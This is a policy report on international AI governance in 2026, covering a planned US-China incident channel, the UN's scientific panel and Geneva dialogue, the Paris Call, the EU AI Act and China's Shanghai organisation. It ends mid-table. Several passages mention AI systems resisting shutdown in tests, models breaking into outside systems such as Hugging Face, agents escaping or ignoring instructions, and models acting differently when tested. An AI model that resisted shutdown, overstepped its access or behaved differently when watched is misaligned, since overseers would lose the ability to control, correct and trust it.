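It is unclear whether the November session took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's report of that meeting nor Reuters' account of his interview the next day mentions a separate session on AI. On November 24, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as set for that month. The two governments have agreed to the channel but have published no opening date, staff or rules for it. In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum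 on crisis communication "as soon as possible," in the Chinese foreign ministry's words. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Optimists point to changes since the spring. Yuyuan Tantian, which had warned that safety talks might become a tool of containment, wrote in the autumn that cooperation looked more likely than a few months earlier and that both governments were willing. Fudan University (2026) considers the long-term prospects promising. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system, as well as warnings. This would address the cause of incidents as well as their effects, but Trump would have to accept something close to the regulation he has rejected.

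Some analysts doubt that the truce between the two countries will last. Those interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington to test it. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* had already described the promise of the channels announced in May as uncertain. Past calls that went unanswered also give reason for doubt.

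The sceptics are probably right about the dialogue's larger ambitions, at least while Trump treats AI as a race to win. The incident channel has better prospects because it requires little of each government and protects its own networks. Outsiders will be able to judge its progress fairly easily by whether the two governments name the offices responsible and start exchanging test messages. Those two steps would be more than they achieved in the two years after Geneva.

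## The United Nations scientific panel, dialogue and call for a global framework

An incident channel between the United States and China would leave out every other country. Neither government has promised to warn a bank in Barbados or a hospital in Kenya if an escaped AI agent reached it. The United Nations is the obvious place to include those countries, and China favours using it, but Trump does not. The UN has set up a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments, and its secretary-general, António Guterres, has asked for a global framework by late 2027. Neither the panel nor the meeting can require a government or a company to do anything.

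### The two bodies and their limits

In September 2024, the UN General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, decided to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Diplomats needed another eleven months to agree on the rules, which the Assembly adopted by consensus in August 2025. Under these rules, the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel assesses the evidence and governments discuss it at the dialogue.

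The panel's 40 members serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The secretary-general holds an open call and proposes a full list of members for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the first panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. That panel includes two Americans and two Chinese, the most the rules allow. Its members elected Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

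Both bodies may address only non-military AI. The panel's yearly report must be "non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments that a common safety test misses dangerous behaviour but can't tell them to require a better one. The panel reviews existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to demand data from a company or to examine a model. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, and its co-chairs write a summary that no government has to accept.

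The United States let the rules pass in 2025, but in February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member's links to state institutions. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes the American delegate as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate."

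The panel can't make recommendations, so it can hardly dictate anything. But a government that expects to resist international rules has some reason to oppose an official scientific consensus, because other governments will cite it when they propose those rules.

### What the panel has reported

The panel first met in March 2026 and wrote its preliminary report in three months. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) finds that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Governments often can't check for themselves, because their experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma," in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it.

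The panel's report came out on July 1. As an example of systems that violate their safety instructions, its summary cited laboratory tests in which models tried to avoid being shut down. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed another example, the Hugging Face breach.

One of the panel's less noticed findings is that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides." A developer in San Francisco that tests mainly in English is unlikely to catch such a mistake. The panel returned to the subject in a thematic brief on November 22, in which it recommended local testing but did not tell any government to pay for it.

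The panel says it doesn't yet know how AI will affect employment overall, or how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. It counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, and found little evidence of how well they work in practice. This lack of evidence is a concern for any proposal that the UN add another.

Critics have mostly questioned the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the panel never explains how it secures and demonstrates that independence. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Oweke adds that governments wanted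 UN staff to handle only administration and logistics. However, UN University staff helped with editing and drafting, and several UN agencies supplied rapporteurs. The drafting staff answered to the panel on content, which is a reasonable safeguard, but outsiders have no way to check it. In February, Britain asked the members to publish their working procedures, including how they handle disagreements. Doing so would take very little effort and would answer much of the criticism.

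### Comparison with the climate panel

The UN's best-known scientific body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. The designers of the AI panel borrowed the idea from the IPCC but changed most of the structure and procedures.

| | AI panel | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports | Every year | Every six to seven years |
| Authors | 40 appointed members | Hundreds of scientists, chosen for each report |
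| Who sets the procedures | The panel | Member governments |
| Who approves the summary | The panel | Member governments, line by line |
| Recommends policies | No | No |

A scientific panel can settle questions of fact well enough that governments stop arguing about them in public. The IPCC did this for whether human emissions are warming the planet. It couldn't settle which countries should cut their emissions or how much risk is acceptable, because those are disputes about interests and values. The AI panel might similarly establish how often AI agents ignore instructions, but the United States and China could accept its figure and still prefer to race each other to develop AI.

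The IPCC's findings have political weight mainly because governments approve them. A minister can't easily dismiss a summary that the ministry's own delegates approved sentence by sentence. But approval is slow, and Oweke notes that it has become harder as climate politics has become more bitter. Developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the AI panel, and richer countries refused. The panel therefore works faster, but no government has endorsed its findings.

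The panel probably had to work this way. It cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows three to eight times in a year, and even the slower rate would multiply it more than a thousandfold over a six-year report cycle. The six-year figure is not a forecast, but while most of what climate scientists wrote six years ago is still true, a description of AI written at the start of such a cycle would be out of date by the end.

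Climate scientists also have their own thermometers and satellites, while the companies that build frontier models own much of the evidence on them. A yearly report can't fix that, and it is also slow. The panel's best tool may be the thematic brief, which it can issue at any time, although Oweke warns that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the main report. In July the panel named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among its likely subjects. Loss of control was not on the list, but it should be after the summer's incidents. Bengio also chairs the separate International AI Safety Report, which covers much of the same evidence, so the panel could build on that work.

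### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. It drew more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures, with more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

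Guterres opened the meeting by warning about the speed of AI, the concentration of power over it and the damage it does to shared facts. According to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, the UN's text of the speech, he asked for common minimum standards for frontier systems and common ways to measure their risks. He also proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can reach and would connect a child in distress to a human. He promised recommendations for a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power in poorer countries.

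The American delegation kept a low profile. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that an adviser from the White House science office spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The European Commission's representative stressed the need for independent science and warned against a race to the bottom.

In February, China's delegate had asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves, as a "core issue." China is also building an alternative. Ten days after the Geneva meeting, it opened its own AI conference in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters there. China can support both, but a developing country that gets chips and training from Shanghai will have less reason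 to wait for a UN fund.

Developing countries mostly wanted resources. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asks for financing and measurable progress on existing promises. In the six months of consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. These priorities conflict less than they seem to, because a government without a computer incident response team can do little with a warning about a runaway agent. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, cites World Bank figures that high-income countries have 500 such teams and low-income countries have six.

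The meeting produced no commitments, only a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. GDN Online reported at the time that nobody had intended it to produce a treaty. Experts who discussed the meeting with Tanner and colleagues later that month disagreed about its value. Several thought it had given governments in the global South their first real chance to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract. A second meeting will take place in New York in May 2027. The Assembly will decide whether either body continues at a review during its session that opens that September.

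### Guterres's call for a framework

Concern about AI grew at the UN after the summer. During the General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, up from three in 2017. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026), Guterres said on September 23, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, that the world couldn't afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety" and that governments couldn't ignore warnings from people on the front lines of the technology. Amodei, Musk and Altman had given him a new argument, because critics could not easily accuse the UN of inventing a danger that the companies themselves described.

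Guterres made his most specific request on November 23, at a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). As allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) sets out, it would include:

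- shared safety measures, safeguards and standards
- common approaches to testing
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support for countries that can't put these into practice alone

Guterres also wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses. This may be the most useful part of his proposal, because one developer's disclosure can lead another to look for the same problem, as OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to do in July. The planned US-China channel would not serve this purpose, since it is meant to warn a rival in an emergency.

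The framework's weak point is oversight. Gill told reporters before the summit that it is "not a treaty, it's not regulation," but something countries can use to build their own safety institutions, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Such a document seems unlikely to place an American or Chinese company under independent oversight, because evaluators would need access to the models, and only the companies or their home governments can grant it. Guterres told the Security Council the next day that the companies must be accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines are (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)), but those makers answer to regulators who can keep a product off the market.

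The General Assembly is the body most likely to adopt the framework. It can pass a resolution without American consent, though a resolution on this subject would not be legally binding. The timing also fits, because the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue have to consult governments on "common understandings" about AI governance to inform the review that begins that autumn. The Security Council could impose binding duties, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. A treaty would almost certainly take longer than a year.

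A global framework has some support. By November 20, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier models. Participants at the Bridgetown summit urged support for an international initiative to keep those models under human control. But the summit had no negotiated outcome and left out military AI, and its formal call to action was for more investment in poorer countries. The UN expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts to attend. The United States is the most likely opponent, given its vote on the panel and Trump's opposition to global rules. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

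The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, made a more concrete proposal that contracts for AI include a "kill switch," a right for buyers to cut off their country's access to a model in an emergency. She also agreed that a frontier company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and can't impose such terms alone, but a hundred countries might succeed if they all wrote them into their contracts. The switch would help if a model that a country relied on malfunctioned. It wouldn't stop an agent attacking from servers abroad, so compensation matters too.

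### Talks on autonomous weapons

Neither UN body may discuss military AI, so governments negotiate about autonomous weapons in separate talks. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so any participant can block an agreement.

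In 2023 Guterres asked states to agree by 2026 to a binding ban on weapons that work without human control. On November 24, 2026, he was still asking the Security Council for negotiations to begin. The year will therefore end without a treaty, after more than a decade of discussion. Most countries want a treaty. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly for more talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States joined the opponents in 2025.

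Military powers have both practical and selfish objections to a ban. It would need a definition that separates a drone hunting people from the automatic guns that ships use against missiles, and an inspector can't easily tell whether a drone's software would let it attack without a human order. But the talks have failed mainly because some of the states developing these weapons expect to gain from them, and the consensus rule lets them delay an agreement.

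### Whether the UN is the right place

The best argument for the UN is that it includes the countries that will live with the results. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at Geneva had never taken part in any discussion of AI governance. Their consent matters in practice because companies can build data centres in many countries, smugglers can move chips through them, and an escaped agent can run on servers in any of them. A government that had no part in writing the rules has little reason to spend money enforcing them.

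Limits on frontier development don't seem to require negotiations among all countries, since a voice in the talks doesn't guarantee influence. By the panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. An agreement between those two would cover about 90% of that computing power, and 191 more delegations might only slow the negotiation down. The case for including every country is stronger for incident warnings and testing in local languages, where the countries without large clusters have the most to gain.

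The veto applies only in the Security Council, so it can't stop the General Assembly from adopting an AI framework. A majority in the Assembly can outvote the great powers but can't make them comply. In 2017, 122 states adopted a UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no country that has them has joined. The United States could likewise stay out of an AI framework adopted over its objections.

The UN was slow, taking 22 months to get from the decision to create a scientific panel to the panel's first report. Most of that time went on diplomacy, and the scientists needed only three months once they had met. Now that the panel exists, the next report should not have to wait for another negotiation unless the General Assembly reopens the mandate in 2027.

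The UN's lack of technical capacity is a harder objection to answer. The resolution required the secretary-general to support both bodies from existing resources, and the panel depended on donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic group. The UN has no laboratory that could test a frontier model. It could rely on national institutes such as Britain's, but its independent oversight would then depend on a few rich governments. The alternative is an inspection agency with its own staff and budget, which states would have to create by treaty.

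The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more encouraging precedent than the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out its core in the 1960s. Other states then won changes, including a promise of negotiations on disarmament, and the General Assembly endorsed the text in 1968. Almost every country eventually joined. Following the same sequence for AI would require the United States and China to agree first on something worth extending to others, and their incident channel is the only candidate so far.

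## Summit pledges, the Paris Call and European law

Since 2023, some governments have met at a series of AI summits without waiting for the United States and China to agree or for the UN to act. Each government can choose which pledges to sign, and companies often sign too. These pledges are quick to write, but all have been voluntary. The European Union took longer and passed a law, which applies to American and Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe, whether or not they agree with it.

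### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. All 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, also agreed with leading companies that public bodies would test new models before release.

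Governments kept their promise to study the risks by commissioning a joint scientific report and continuing to meet. The companies were slower to keep theirs. In the spring of 2024, Britain's new AI Safety Institute still had no early access to several companies' models. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

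The promises became more specific in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, stating which risks it would consider intolerable. Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026) notes that the companies also accepted the principle of outside evaluation. In extreme cases, they promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't bring its risk below a threshold they had set themselves. China's government attended the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

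The Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing a framework, so outsiders could check whether companies had met it. By spring 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published one, though one of the 12 frameworks was only a draft. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, since each company chooses its own threshold and can change it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring the commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

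France called the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit, and investment got much of the attention. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that promised almost nothing about frontier models. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than safety and warned against excessive regulation. The British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security. Macron announced that France and Europe would "accelerate." CeSIA, a French AI safety group, wrote in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* that the summit brought no significant progress on international coordination on risks.

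At India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and Britain again signed on, joining China and more than 80 other signatories. The declaration they endorsed was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, with voluntary measures such as a charter on wider access. Leading companies promised to publish aggregate data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. Some already published such data, so the first promise was easy to keep. The second addressed a real weakness, but the companies set no standard for how much testing would be enough. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

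India had called its seven working groups chakras, and CeSIA mocked the result in the title of *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"). CeSIA argued that voluntary principles are bound to be abandoned, circumvented or ignored. The Seoul record is somewhat better than that argument suggests, since most of the companies published a framework. But publishing a document requires little of a company, and nobody has yet shown that the pledge made any company give up a valuable model.

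The summits' names roughly reflect the change in subject, from "safety" in 2023 to "action" and then "impact." Trump's return to office was one cause of the change. European governments also feared falling behind, and poorer countries wanted access to the technology more than limits on it. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, AI executives joined the leaders for a working lunch, and the discussions included incident sharing. But Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's own system for companies to report how they manage AI risks.

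The summer's intrusions then turned attention back to safety. On September 21, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. France had not signed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, Macron held a meeting of his own and warned of "real risks to our collective security" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

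### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of that meeting, held on November 9, 2026. About 50 people took part, many of them by video, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed that day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies that also signed: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The United States did not sign, although Bessent had taken part, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Google, Meta and xAI had made the Seoul commitments in 2024, so the Paris Call covers fewer leading American developers than the older pledge does.

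The declaration remained open and published lists soon disagreed, so it is slightly unclear who has signed the Paris Call. Technomedia counted twelve states by November 10, including Kenya but not Britain or Japan. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine, including Britain and Japan. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) says that the British prime minister joined the call and plans to advance work on AI standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, but doesn't mention a signature.

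The text divides the promises as follows:

- All signatories will work on a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk." They will also build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
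- Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. They recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.
- Governments, researchers and developers will share information about serious incidents and early signs of danger. They see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

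The shutdown promise is perhaps the most useful for accidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because it covers models that a company is still testing. Both companies signed it. But the promise can't cover downloaded copies of open-weight models, and the developers only "acknowledge the risk" from users who remove such models' safeguards.

The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, but in a country whose authorities have set no standard for frontier models, a company can comply by doing nothing new. The wording on checking compliance varies between versions. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include "verification" among the matters that need urgent results, while the Canadian version leaves the word out.

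CeSIA said the Paris Call lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc reported that it contains no shared risk limits. Technomedia pointed out that it also has no timetable or penalties. The signers argue that the declaration is a start. Its text refers to laying "the necessary foundations," and Macron said the meeting had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities: independent and public evaluation, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers.

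The criticism seems right about the deadlines. The Seoul signatories had a deadline for publishing their frameworks, so anyone could count the eight companies that missed it. The Paris repository has no deadline, so nobody will be able to say that it is late. The lack of shared limits matters too, but a common test would still be an improvement. Suppose one company refuses to release a model that completes more than 40% of a set of simulated cyberattacks, and another sets its limit at 60% on the same test. The first would withhold a model that completes half of them, and the second would release it. If the results were published, governments and customers could at least see the difference and ask the second company to explain it. At present the two companies might use different tests, and then nobody could compare their limits.

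### The scientific report and the institutes

The Paris signatories can build on two projects that began at the early summits. One is the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at Bletchley Park commissioned and Yoshua Bengio chairs. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The United States did not back that edition, although it had taken part in the first. Like the UN's panel, the report assesses evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

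The 2026 edition reports that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability or tendency could go unnoticed until after release. This weakens every promise to test models before release. A developer could publish every test result in the format that the Paris signatories want and still give a misleading picture.

The report has influenced rules without binding anyone. California drew on it for SB 53, a state law that requires developers to report serious incidents. Experts who met Tanner and colleagues in July said that its categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk also appear in Chinese AI law and guide how China tracks such risks. This is some evidence that rivals can come to share a vocabulary even when they won't sign the same pledge, although both countries might have arrived at such broad categories without the report.

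The other project is a network of government AI safety institutes, announced in Seoul and launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a founding member. The members run joint tests mainly to check whether different institutes get the same results from the same model.

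They have published three such exercises.

1. In late 2024, institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Small differences in how they ran the tests changed the results.
2. In a second exercise, published in June 2025, they tested two models' safeguards in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English.
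3. In July 2025, they moved on to AI agents, testing for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

This work is slow, but a common risk limit would be of little use without it. If two institutes can get different scores from the same model, a company could choose the more favourable score. None of the exercises gave an institute the power to delay a release.

Several bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris signatories want it to help make test methods and results easier to compare across countries.

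CAISI, the American institute, still has access to the most important developers. It made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. But an executive order of June 2, 2026, created a separate system in which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in the lead, doesn't specify what they should test in that period, and leaves it unclear whether CAISI's evaluations will be part of the system. The order also rules out any compulsory licence. The United States still takes part in the shared technical work, but its foreign partners can't be sure which office will have the results.

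### The Council of Europe's convention

The summit texts are all declarations. The first international treaty specifically about AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature on September 5, 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The convention has more than a dozen signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the European Union. China did not take part in the negotiations.

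Parties must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks to these, provide oversight, and give people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected a way to complain. For example, if a welfare office used software to stop someone's benefits, that person should be able to get enough information to challenge the decision. Governments must also consider whether some uses call for a ban or moratorium.

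The treaty does much less about frontier AI. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, but each party can choose whether to apply the same duties to other companies or use "other appropriate measures." It excludes national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though these must still respect international law. It also excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The models that broke into outside systems in 2026 were undergoing tests, so lawyers could argue over whether the treaty would have covered them.

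Each party would report to a conference of the parties, which would discuss how countries are carrying out the convention. The convention provides for no inspectors or fines. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. At the end of 2025, no signatory had ratified it. The United States signed under Biden, but ratification would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Trump opposes global agreements on AI in principle. Even if five other signatories ratify it, the convention will probably do more to help people harmed by unfair automated decisions than to prevent the dangers discussed at Bletchley Park.

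### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Unlike a treaty, it needs no consent from the countries where frontier developers work. It applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Developers outside the EU must usually appoint a representative inside it for the authorities to contact. American and Chinese companies can avoid the law by staying out of the EU market, but they would lose access to about 450 million people.

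All developers of general-purpose models must document how they built the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Some of these duties are lighter for open-weight models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk," which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed could perform that many in about a month. A large Chinese data centre such as Horinger would need less than four days at the same efficiency, so the threshold covers powerful Chinese models too.

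Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Companies that follow it make a first report within two days of learning that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the law and show in another way that it does.

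Google and Meta therefore have legal duties in Europe to test their most capable models and report incidents, although neither signed the Paris Call. The main advantage of a law over a declaration is that it applies to companies whether or not they sign. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and have it restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

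Several of the law's deadlines have already passed, and the European Union has postponed one of the most important:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and transparency rules |
| August 2027 | The same duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
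| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems, for example in hiring or education, originally due in August 2026 |

The EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems by 16 months in a law called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards companies need were not ready. European standards bodies had approved the first of them by July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. When the Commission proposed the change, CeSIA objected in *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* that it would make AI companies "judges and parties," able to exempt their own systems. The objection is reasonable for the rules on how businesses and public bodies use AI, but weaker for the duties on frontier models, which the EU did not postpone.

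The law has more serious gaps for those models. It does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It is also uncertain how far the law applies to a model that a company keeps for internal use, even though such a model could help build its successors or escape from a test. Developers assess their own models and don't need permission to release them, though the Commission can step in later.

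Technomedia asks who could make a company delay a launch if an independent test revealed a danger. In Europe, the Commission now can, if it acts in time. But it could only keep the model out of Europe, and the company could still release it in the United States. Some developers have already given up European customers for a particular product, as Meta did when it kept several of its image-processing Llama models out of the EU because of regulatory uncertainty there.

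The Commission's power to impose fines is also new. It began on August 2, 2026, so it is too early to judge how the Commission will treat a large American company, particularly when any penalty could become part of a trade dispute with Trump.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has proposed a permanent institution rather than a pledge or a law for developers. Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted the idea later that year. On July 16, 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to establish it. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction." It follows the purposes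 of the UN Charter but operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) points out.

The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Ethiopia and Cameroon. No Western power joined. Some of the experts who met with Tanner and colleagues called the organisation more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said few African countries had joined. The second criticism is only partly fair. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African founders, over a third of the total, although more than forty African countries did not join.

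The criticism about commitments is stronger. The Chinese ministry's description of the agreement mentions no safety standard for frontier models, no joint tests and no duty to report incidents. A treaty can create an organisation with a budget and voting rules without restricting what any member does with AI. If Chinese developers don't face new limits, the organisation will mostly distribute technology and training and gather support for China's preferred rules. That could still be valuable to its members. The experts thought China had so far helped other countries more through its freely available models than through diplomacy.

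The US State Department launched a competing group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things that AI depends on. It had 24 signatories after its second summit in June 2026, and 35 countries, including the United States, signed a separate statement in favour of AI-driven growth. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models after the US government held up the release of Claude Fable 5.

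Some experts worried that Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation would divide AI governance into two blocs. Kazakhstan has joined both, which suggests that countries outside the rivalry would prefer to take what they can from each. China's larger problem is showing what the organisation can do. The signing in July settled where it would be based and who its founders were, but it also needs ratifications, money, staff and a programme of work. Its members will have to decide whether to include safety in that programme or leave it only in the founding text.

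### The four questions

The last column of the table gives the formal consequences of a breach. Bad publicity is possible in every case.

| Arrangement | What the parties promise | Who is bound | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Study frontier risks together | 28 countries and the EU, politically | Nobody | Nothing |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Publish safety frameworks and hold back models above a risk threshold | 20 companies, voluntarily | Mostly the companies themselves | Nothing |
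| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, politically | Nobody | Nothing |
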